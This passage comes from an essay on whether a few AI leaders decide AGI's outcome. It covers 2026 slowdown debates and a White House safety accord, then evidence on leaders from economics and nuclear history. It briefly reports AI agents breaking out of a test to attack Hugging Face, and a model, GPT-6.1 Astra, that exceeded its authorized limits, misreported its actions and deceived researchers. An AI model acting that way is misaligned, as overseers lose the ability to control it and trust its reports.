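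*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more money at once, but it built up a risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, as well as from appetite for risk. If people respond to what their opponents do, then what leaders expect of each other matters. But each participant's risk was private, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who had no part in the race. Responding to opponents is also not specific to AI races, since people do it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

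The heads of the AI companies seem to distrust one another strongly. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs are racing because they fear one another, and that each chief executive believes he is the one who can be trusted with AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a rival that came close to AGI first and would help it instead, but only if the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A company that considers itself the safest will rarely judge that a rival meets those conditions.

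Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. This "race to the top", as he calls it, is a plausible way to spread things like better testing, which help with hiring and cost little. A long delay is different because it loses a company customers and gives its rivals time to catch up.

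### The calls of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, after months of growing pressure, the people running the leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to go slower. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the US government to develop the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI model host Hugging Face. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

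On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as unworkable. He said he changed his mind because AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack worried him. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

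He also answered the old objection that nobody would know how to use the extra time from a slowdown. He thought the objection was good in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone competently and studying them was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

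Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

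Anthropic committed only to the first step, and evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. The second step would have involved competitors agreeing to limit what they make. Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed, which would mean the heads of all three leading labs wanted to slow down.

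Zuckerberg opposed a collective slowdown, saying every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, also played down the danger.

Other critics suspected Amodei's motives. Trent called the word "frontier" a moat, a way to keep competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure was dangerous and argued that regulation could change the companies' incentives, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A coordinated slowdown might well suit the leader. Altman's agreement is harder to explain this way, since by Karpf's account OpenAI was losing. But Altman may have thought he risked nothing by agreeing, because President Trump had dismissed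 fears of extinction two days earlier and seemed unlikely to allow a slowdown.

On September 13, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. He said there could be guardrails, but that the people raising the subject were "bringing up things that won't happen". Soon afterwards he posted that AI taking over the world was a hoax. At the United Nations the following week, he rejected global attempts to regulate AI, while Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge to China. But Amodei hadn't asked for a moratorium, and had written that pacing did not mean halting training.

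### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had raised doubts about whether it would stay within its authorized limits and report its own actions accurately (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

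The company chose to hold the model back, and no law required it to. But a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did is also a bad product, especially if it is designed to work unsupervised, so a company that cared only about money might have canceled it too.

OpenAI's other decisions around that date are mixed evidence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29 the company announced a large range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. The same day, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He seems to have thought that going public would make caution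 harder, which supports the structural explanation, but the fact that he could postpone the sale counts against it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Also on September 29, Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House, and he and several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had recently decided that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" in official language. The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

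Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists six executives who signed:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who attended in Altman's place
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

Accounts differ about Huang. The South Korean news report *트럼프, AI 기업 수장과 오찬...'백악관 SI 협약' 서명* (정, 2026) names only the other five. It also gives the accord's subtitle, which translates as a joint commitment on frontier responsibility.

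The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train advanced models. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

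The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, but that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. People who wanted a slower pace got better inspection instead, because none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

*After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had raised safety concerns during the talks. He called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump had promised earlier that day to "never stifle" AI. Still, he had gone from calling the danger a hoax to hosting an agreement about it in roughly two weeks.

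### Did anyone slow down?

The companies kept releasing models. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October, and by November Mowshowitz was reviewing Anthropic's new models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. By early December, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, so canceling GPT-6.1 left it without its next flagship for at most about two months.

Anthropic's own restrictions went further than the accord. Herbst reports that on October 9 the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught models that misbehaved. Lotz describes two more measures, which Amodei disclosed on November 30. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced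 the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it looks smaller next to the speed of progress. If Anthropic lost six weeks of a year but otherwise kept up the 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimated, the other 46 weeks would still bring as much progress as 87 weeks at the old pace. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can do other useful work while training waits. The 14-day rule would take eight weeks a year if Anthropic trained four such models, but its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

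A leading company chose to delay, and neither its investors nor its rivals prevented it. But outsiders can't easily tell how long the gap would have been without that choice, and a delay of weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said he wanted.

Governments made less progress with each other. Around the time of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could help two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Because the American companies never adopted a joint limit, nobody learned whether Chinese companies would have matched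 one.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. If they won, a judge would stop several rivals at once, which the executives say they can't do alone, but the order wouldn't bind companies in China.

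Amodei still opposes a halt, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". In his November essay he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. He also made almost exactly the choice claim, arguing that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and rejecting the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

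### Powerless, overruled or unwilling?

On one reading of these months, the company heads were powerless. They ran the leading labs, said they were frightened, and carried on. They also asked the government to help them coordinate, as sincere people stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would. OpenAI's canceled model and Anthropic's delay show they had some freedom, but only on the scale of weeks or a couple of months. On this reading, the choice claim is false of company heads, though it could still be true of governments.

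Another reading is that Trump decided the matter. Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted to coordinate, but antitrust law may have prevented it, and Trump refused to help. If a different president would have helped, both the choice claim and the few-people claim look strong, but the person who mattered wasn't the head of an AI company. But any president would worry about China, and Johnson also cited China when he opposed a moratorium. Congress would also have had to pass any new law, and Trump couldn't have forced Zuckerberg and Amodei to trust each other.

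The leaders may also have been able to do much more but unwilling to do it alone. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train a more powerful model that autumn. Amodei made his most important steps depend on other people, and the step he took alone was one of those that required the least sacrifice. If this is right, the leaders had a choice and made it, although they could reply that slowing down alone would only have given the lead to someone less careful. Whether that is an excuse or a good reason depends on how the less careful rival would behave, which also distinguishes the two games.

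The episode doesn't show which reading is correct, because the outcome was likely under all three. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in each, and thinks that public calls for a slowdown followed by no binding limit were 90% likely if the leaders were powerless, 85% likely if Trump was decisive, and 80% likely if the leaders were unwilling. Their confidence in the three readings should then move from one third each to about 35%, 33% and 31%. The readings can also be true together. Trump's refusal may have made the leaders less willing to act alone, because each had less reason to expect the others to follow.

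Only cases under different conditions, such as past attempts at arms control, could show whether leaders can choose otherwise or competition chooses for them. For AI, a useful test would be whether a leading company could slow down alone for a year and keep its customers and staff. If it could, the claim that leaders are powerless would be hard to defend.

A change of politicians would test the other readings. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. Trump's refusal would look much less important if the government offered the companies a waiver and they still raced, or if Congress drafted the speed limits Amodei has asked for and the companies lobbied against them.

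## How much did individual leaders matter at past turning points?

We can't tell from the autumn of 2026 how much the heads of AI companies mattered, because nobody can rerun it with different people in charge. Historians have the same problem with every famous leader. But economists have used the unexpected deaths of past leaders to estimate what difference a change of leader makes.

### Great men and their times

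The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle said in 1840 that the history of the world was "but the biography of great men". Leo Tolstoy took nearly the opposite view in *War and Peace* (1869). In his account of the Battle of Borodino, Napoleon gives orders all day from behind the lines, but the situation has changed by the time they arrive and nobody carries them out. Tolstoy thought that countless small decisions determined what armies did, and that historians credited the commanders afterwards.

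The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had another objection. He wrote of the great man in *The Study of Sociology* (1873), "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." This is true, but it doesn't settle how much leaders matter, which depends on how different their replacements would have been. France produced Napoleon, and he may still have changed it far more than the next most likely general would have.

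The sociologist Max Weber took a position in between. He thought individuals could matter a lot, but mainly where no bureaucracy or strong tradition constrained them.

### When a leader dies

Comparing a country before and after an election or a coup is a poor test of a leader's effect, because voters and generals often remove leaders when the economy is already in trouble. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths is not connected to the economy in this way. Their data cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died this way, and 57 of the deaths had usable growth figures from before and after. For each of the 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after.

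Growth rates vary anyway, so "Do Leaders Matter?" tested whether they changed more than usual when a leader died. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. From this, the paper estimates that a leader who is one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country about 16% richer after ten years. The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result like this would turn up about 2% of the time on one test and 6% on the other.

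Some leaders' deaths were followed by faster growth and others by slower growth, and the average change was close to zero. In one extreme case, Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized private land and fought an insurgency, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. If the variance of these changes is 31% above normal, leaders account for only 0.31/1.31 of it, or about 24%.

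The effect came almost entirely from autocracies. Around the deaths of 29 autocrats, the variance was 62% above normal, and the estimated effect of a better leader rose to 2.1 points a year. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was especially clear among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and absent among 15 who had them. These groups are small, but the pattern is what Weber would have expected.

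The result for democracies may mean that laws and legislatures leave a leader little room to affect growth, or that the successors resembled the leaders who died, as a deputy from the same party often does. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their test detects no effect when successive leaders are alike, even if those leaders have plenty of power.

It is also hard to tell which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found a statistically significant effect for only a few. Leaders can therefore matter in general even though growth figures are weak evidence about any particular leader. This makes it harder to improve the outcome of AGI by putting the right person in charge.

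### When an assassin misses

In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Bad weather had prevented him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007, published in a journal in 2009) uses luck of this kind to study the effects of assassinations.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts to kill a national leader between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries, so the economists compared successful attempts only with failed ones. Once an attack has begun, whether the leader dies depends a lot on chance. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off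 his chest and killed several bystanders instead.

They found the following differences between successful and failed attempts:

- Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely by the following year. The difference was still there after ten years but had mostly faded after 20.
- Over the two decades after an autocrat's death, the share of leadership changes that followed the rules was 19 points higher.
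- Killing a democratic leader had no effect on either measure.
- A leader's death did not affect whether a new war began. It tended to make small existing wars worse, and there was weaker evidence that it brought large ones to an earlier end.

When Lincoln died, Benjamin Disraeli told the British parliament that assassination had never changed the history of the world. For autocracies, that looks wrong.

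A dictator who survives an assassination attempt may crack down on his opponents, so a comparison of successful and failed attempts can't show how much of a difference comes from the deaths and how much from the failures. Further analysis suggested that the deaths mattered more, but it relied on comparing years with and without an attempt, and attempts don't happen at random.

### Why an average can miss a turning point

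Jones and Olken remark that their result on new wars, taken literally, suggests that the First World War might have begun even if the gunman in Sarajevo had missed. But an average over many assassination attempts is weak evidence about that one, because most attempts happen in countries without rival alliances ready to mobilize. The data also exclude Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was the heir to the throne and not the ruler.

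The claim that a few leaders could determine the outcome of AGI concerns rare, decisive moments. Economists study leaders' natural deaths because their timing is unrelated to other events, but this also means that most of them fall in ordinary years. Suppose the choice of leader decides something enormous in one tenure out of 50. A sample of 57 would then have about a 32% chance of containing no such case, and a single case would be hard to detect among the other 56. Assassins tend to strike in times of crisis, so the second study comes somewhat closer to examining turning points, but its results are still averages.

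Economists are also limited by what they can measure. John F. Kennedy's decisions in October 1962 may have prevented a nuclear war, but growth figures wouldn't show that.

Leaders do not always matter more in a crisis. A president with 20 minutes to decide may follow the plan the generals have prepared.

Applying either study to companies requires further assumptions. A founder who controls most of the votes looks a bit like an autocrat without a party. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found in 2003 that managers who moved between large American firms took some of their investing and borrowing habits with them. But unlike Machel, company leaders face rivals who can take their customers within months.

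### When the constraints loosen

Political scientists call a turning point a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. In normal times, laws, organizations and economic interests leave a leader few options. During a critical juncture these constraints loosen, somebody makes a choice, and the resulting institutions narrow the options again.

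Capoccia and Kelemen argue that powerful people, rather than many small accidents, usually settle political junctures. They use the example of which side of the road Europeans drive on. Officials in Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests, rather than drivers gradually copying the majority, spread the French practice to much of the continent.

In these terms, the bifurcation thesis says that the arrival of AGI is a critical juncture for the whole future of humanity. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that such claims must specify what a period is critical for, since a crisis can transform a country's political parties but leave its courts unchanged. Similarly, the next few years might settle how governments regulate AI companies without settling anything about humanity's long-term future.

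They also distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a slow cause builds until it crosses a threshold. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be a tipping point, since people's choices in the last year before it became irreversible need not matter more than their choices the year before.

Many scholars identify critical junctures by looking for big changes and working backwards. Capoccia and Kelemen think this is a mistake, because a period when major change was possible but didn't happen is just as critical. Capoccia had studied European democracies between the world wars, including some whose leaders made decisions that helped to save them. Someone who studied only the democracies that collapsed would miss those decisions.

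To assess a near miss, historians have to judge what would have happened otherwise, and plausible stories are easy to invent. They usually guard against this by considering only options that the people involved had, discussed and narrowly rejected. It also helps not to trace the consequences too far, because after enough years much else would have changed too.

Capoccia and Kelemen even offer a formula for how critical a juncture was, though they mean it as an aid to thought and don't expect historians to calculate scores. Let p be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture and q its probability afterwards. Let t be the length of the juncture and T the time from its end to the outcome. The score is then

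(q − p) / (1 − ln q) × ln(T/t)

The first part is 0.33 for a decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60%, and 0.05 for one that raises it from 90% to 95%. A decision made years earlier can therefore be much more critical than the last one before the event, even though the last one is usually more dramatic.

### A submarine near Cuba

The best-known near misses involve nuclear weapons. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree before firing it, two wanted to, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. *Papers*, a 2002 report in the Lawrence Journal-World, quoted a historian as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", and described an American retaliation that would almost certainly have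 been annihilating.

The evidence is less clear than that. The story of the torpedo comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, officers fainting from bad air, and American depth charges exploding next to the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. Then he controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or anyone refusing.

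In a different account from the National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, B-59 had already surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, dazzled the men on the tower with searchlights and fired their cannons alongside. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

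If that is right, the man on the stairs may deserve some of the credit. But Orlov and the other officers whose accounts support the story did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke about that night in public, at a Moscow conference in 1997 (Arkhipov, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*), he left out his own part. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 doesn't mention an incident on B-59, and Russia has yet to declassify many of the records. B-59 did carry the torpedo, and Savitsky probably came close to using it, but exactly what Arkhipov did is less certain.

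The consequences of a launch are even less certain. A nuclear war between the superpowers required at least four more things: the torpedo officer had to obey, the torpedo had to hit, Kennedy had to answer with nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev had to reply in kind. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four was 41%. If each had a 50% chance, it was 6%. Both figures are terrifying, but too low to justify the words "almost certainly".

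Weeks earlier, someone had also decided to put a nuclear torpedo on each of four submarines that might lose contact with Moscow. By Capoccia and Kelemen's measure, that decision may have been more critical than anything that happened on the tower.

### Five missiles that weren't there

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He didn't trust the new system, ground radars showed nothing, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

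Such a mistake was especially dangerous that month. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet leadership feared an American surprise attack. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, while he had a civilian education, and that another officer on that shift might have reported an attack.

But Petrov's job was to report, and he couldn't have launched anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had several minutes to notice that the radars still showed nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. In 1979 and 1980, a training tape and a faulty computer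 chip caused similar alarms in the United States, and other officers recognized those as false. Someone above Petrov would most likely have caught the error too, but historians can't say how likely, because nobody knows how the Soviet leaders would have behaved with a few minutes left to decide.

The two cases are stronger evidence that individual choices matter than that the choices of a few leaders do. One person's decision may have mattered enormously each time, but nobody listing the world's most important decision-makers in 1962 or 1983 would have included either man. In an AI emergency like the one Petrov faced, the person whose decision matters most may be an engineer who happens to be watching the monitoring system.

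### The plan to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear weapons under international control. Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up the original proposal with much help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It would have created an international authority to own uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher by adding punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

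Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying nuclear weapons before discussing inspection. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Their abstentions ended the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

If the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Baruch Plan, there might have been no nuclear arms race. Very few people controlled this choice too, since Truman picked the negotiator and Stalin could reject the result. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's changes would make Soviet agreement less likely. But the plan is a weak example of a near miss by the usual rule for counterfactuals, because governments had the option and discussed it but did not narrowly reject it. Stalin had ordered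 an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors travelling around his country. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans had told him.

Most historians therefore doubt that a more tactful negotiator could have succeeded. They are less sure what would have happened with a different Soviet leader. Any other leader would also have noticed that a rival had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked, which is the structural explanation. But Stalin was the kind of unconstrained autocrat for whom Jones and Olken found the largest effects, so it is hard to separate his country's interests from his own suspicions.

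### Would somebody else have invented it?

Scientists are easier to replace than autocrats, judging by how often two of them make the same discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and Charles Darwin hurried to publish on natural selection because Alfred Russel Wallace had thought of it too. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that once a culture has the elements an invention requires, somebody will combine them.

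Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. After examining 264 of these multiple discoveries, he suspected that many apparently unique ones were multiples too, because scientists drop their work when they learn that someone else has finished first. He still believed in genius. The physicist Lord Kelvin had been involved in at least 32 multiples, so it took many other people to find what he found alone, and without him physics would have reached the same results later.

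Long lists of multiples don't prove that discoveries are inevitable, because luck would also produce some. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this argument in 1979, and a simplified version works as follows:

1. Suppose that each discovery within reach attracts an average of m independent discoverers in some period, scattered at random.
2. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes random events of this kind, the number of discoveries made by three people divided by the number made by two equals m/3.
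3. Merton counted 51 and 179 of these, a ratio of 0.28, so m is about 0.85.
4. The share of discoveries that nobody makes in the period is then e^−0.85, or about 43%.

However, a discovery that nobody makes in one period can still be made in the next. At the same rate, only about 1.4% would remain unmade after five periods. On this model, a particular scientist can greatly affect when a discovery is made but has little effect on whether it is ever made.

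AI seems to fit the same pattern. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models separately found the encryption weaknesses that the companies disclosed in December 2026, and the leading labs are usually only months apart. If the leader of one of these companies had never been born, the world would probably have similar AI slightly later.

### Whether, when and how

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that individuals have less influence over whether a technology appears than over when it appears, what rules govern it, and how people use it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within a few years scientists in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan were studying whether it could make a weapon, so somebody was going to build one. But only the United States built one during the war, after Roosevelt backed a very expensive project that he could have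 turned down. If the bomb had been ready a year later, the United States probably would not have used it on Hiroshima.

On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. Until then, the air force had permission to drop the bombs on Japan as they became available. Truman also used none in the Korean War, although American soldiers were dying there and the Soviet Union had very few bombs to retaliate with. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Historians disagree about how much of this restraint is due to presidents' choices and how much to fear of retaliation, but fear of retaliation explains the early years least well.

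If AGI is similar, company heads and presidents may have little influence over whether it arrives but a lot over who can use it, who inspects it (as in the White House accord of September 2026), and what it can do without permission. That would support a limited version of the claim that the outcome depends on a few leaders.

A bomb does no harm until somebody decides to use it, but people who expect superintelligence to escape its owners' control think that building it is the dangerous step. If they are right, there might be no later decision like Truman's, and the closer precedent is what physicists did before there was a bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, asked his colleagues to stop publishing their results on fission so that Germany couldn't use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published theirs. The following year Szilard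 persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Some historians think the Germans lost valuable time as a result, though their project had many other problems.

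## Does the thesis give too much authority to the leaders it describes?

Some critics think that describing a few AI executives as the people who will decide humanity's future helps give them that power, whether or not the description is accurate. Unlike historians' arguments about Truman, which can't change what he did, claims about these executives can affect what happens, because investors, officials and the executives themselves are listening.

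### Who gains from the story?

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that company heads who warn of extinction while racing to build superintelligence have cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He thinks this role serves their interests because it requires enormous investment, light regulation and very few people in charge.

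The effect is easiest to see in investment. The usual measures of a business seem less relevant, even when a company loses billions, if it might be building the last invention humanity will ever need. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also calls AGI central to the companies' sales pitch and points out that the term can be flexible. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

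The story that AGI is coming whoever builds it can also give governments an excuse not to regulate, even when the AI is already part of their citizens' lives. Altman has written that "the takeoff has started", a line quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. O'Sullivan's examples of people already affected include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators who watch footage of child abuse for low pay. Ordinary laws could help these people, but their problems seem minor when compared with extinction.

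Leaders can also give danger as a reason for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse. For example, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether the evidence missing from METR's report would really have helped other developers.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, rejects the thesis's premise as well as its politics. In the subtitle of his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In an article from Georgia Tech, he says that computer scientists often judge the social effects of technology badly because they are so absorbed in how it works. That is a fair warning about forecasts of mass unemployment or world government, but social scientists have no special insight into what the next model will be able to do.

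This criticism is strongest against people who believe both that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does and that the result depends on who builds it. They can easily conclude that the most responsible company has to build it first, and each company tends to think it is the responsible one. But the bifurcation thesis doesn't require the first belief. Aguirre thinks AGI shouldn't be built because it would largely determine humanity's future.

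### A convenient claim can still be true

If an executive would warn about superintelligence whether or not it was coming, the warning isn't evidence either way. Similarly, a drug company profits when people believe its new drug works, but the drug may still work, and doctors look at the trials to find out.

Some of the critics' evidence looks weaker than it once did. AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, METR has found AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This finding doesn't prove the researchers wrong, but it is better evidence than their expectations.

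O'Sullivan also argues that AGI always seems to be five to 20 years away, which is close enough to attract investment but far enough off to postpone accountability. This was a good point about older forecasts, but it applies less well to Christiano's warning about the next one to three years, because anyone can check in 2029 whether he was right.

Many of the people who tell this story seem to mean it. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes someone at a big AI lab casually telling her that a benevolent AI would probably end up ruling everyone, and that this was at least better than everyone dying. She concludes that such beliefs are sincere and not "marketing hype". People can be sincere about something that also makes them rich, but warnings can also hurt the people who give them. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*,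 Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in September that the president's allies were targeting Amodei for his warnings.

Other believers want to stop the companies altogether rather than have the public trust Altman or Amodei. According to the magazine Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Nate Soares puts them above 95%, and both want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people in the industry are wrong to think nobody can stop the race, because governments could withhold the huge numbers of chips it requires (openparliament.ca). In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted American and Chinese experts at the US Capitol and called for progress toward a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

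AI Now argues that even hostile warnings advertise the product, because they make flawed systems sound all-powerful and encourage the United States to keep those systems from China. Warnings probably do have this effect, but a doctor who warns about a powerful new opioid also tells people that it is powerful, and few would want the doctor to keep quiet for that reason.

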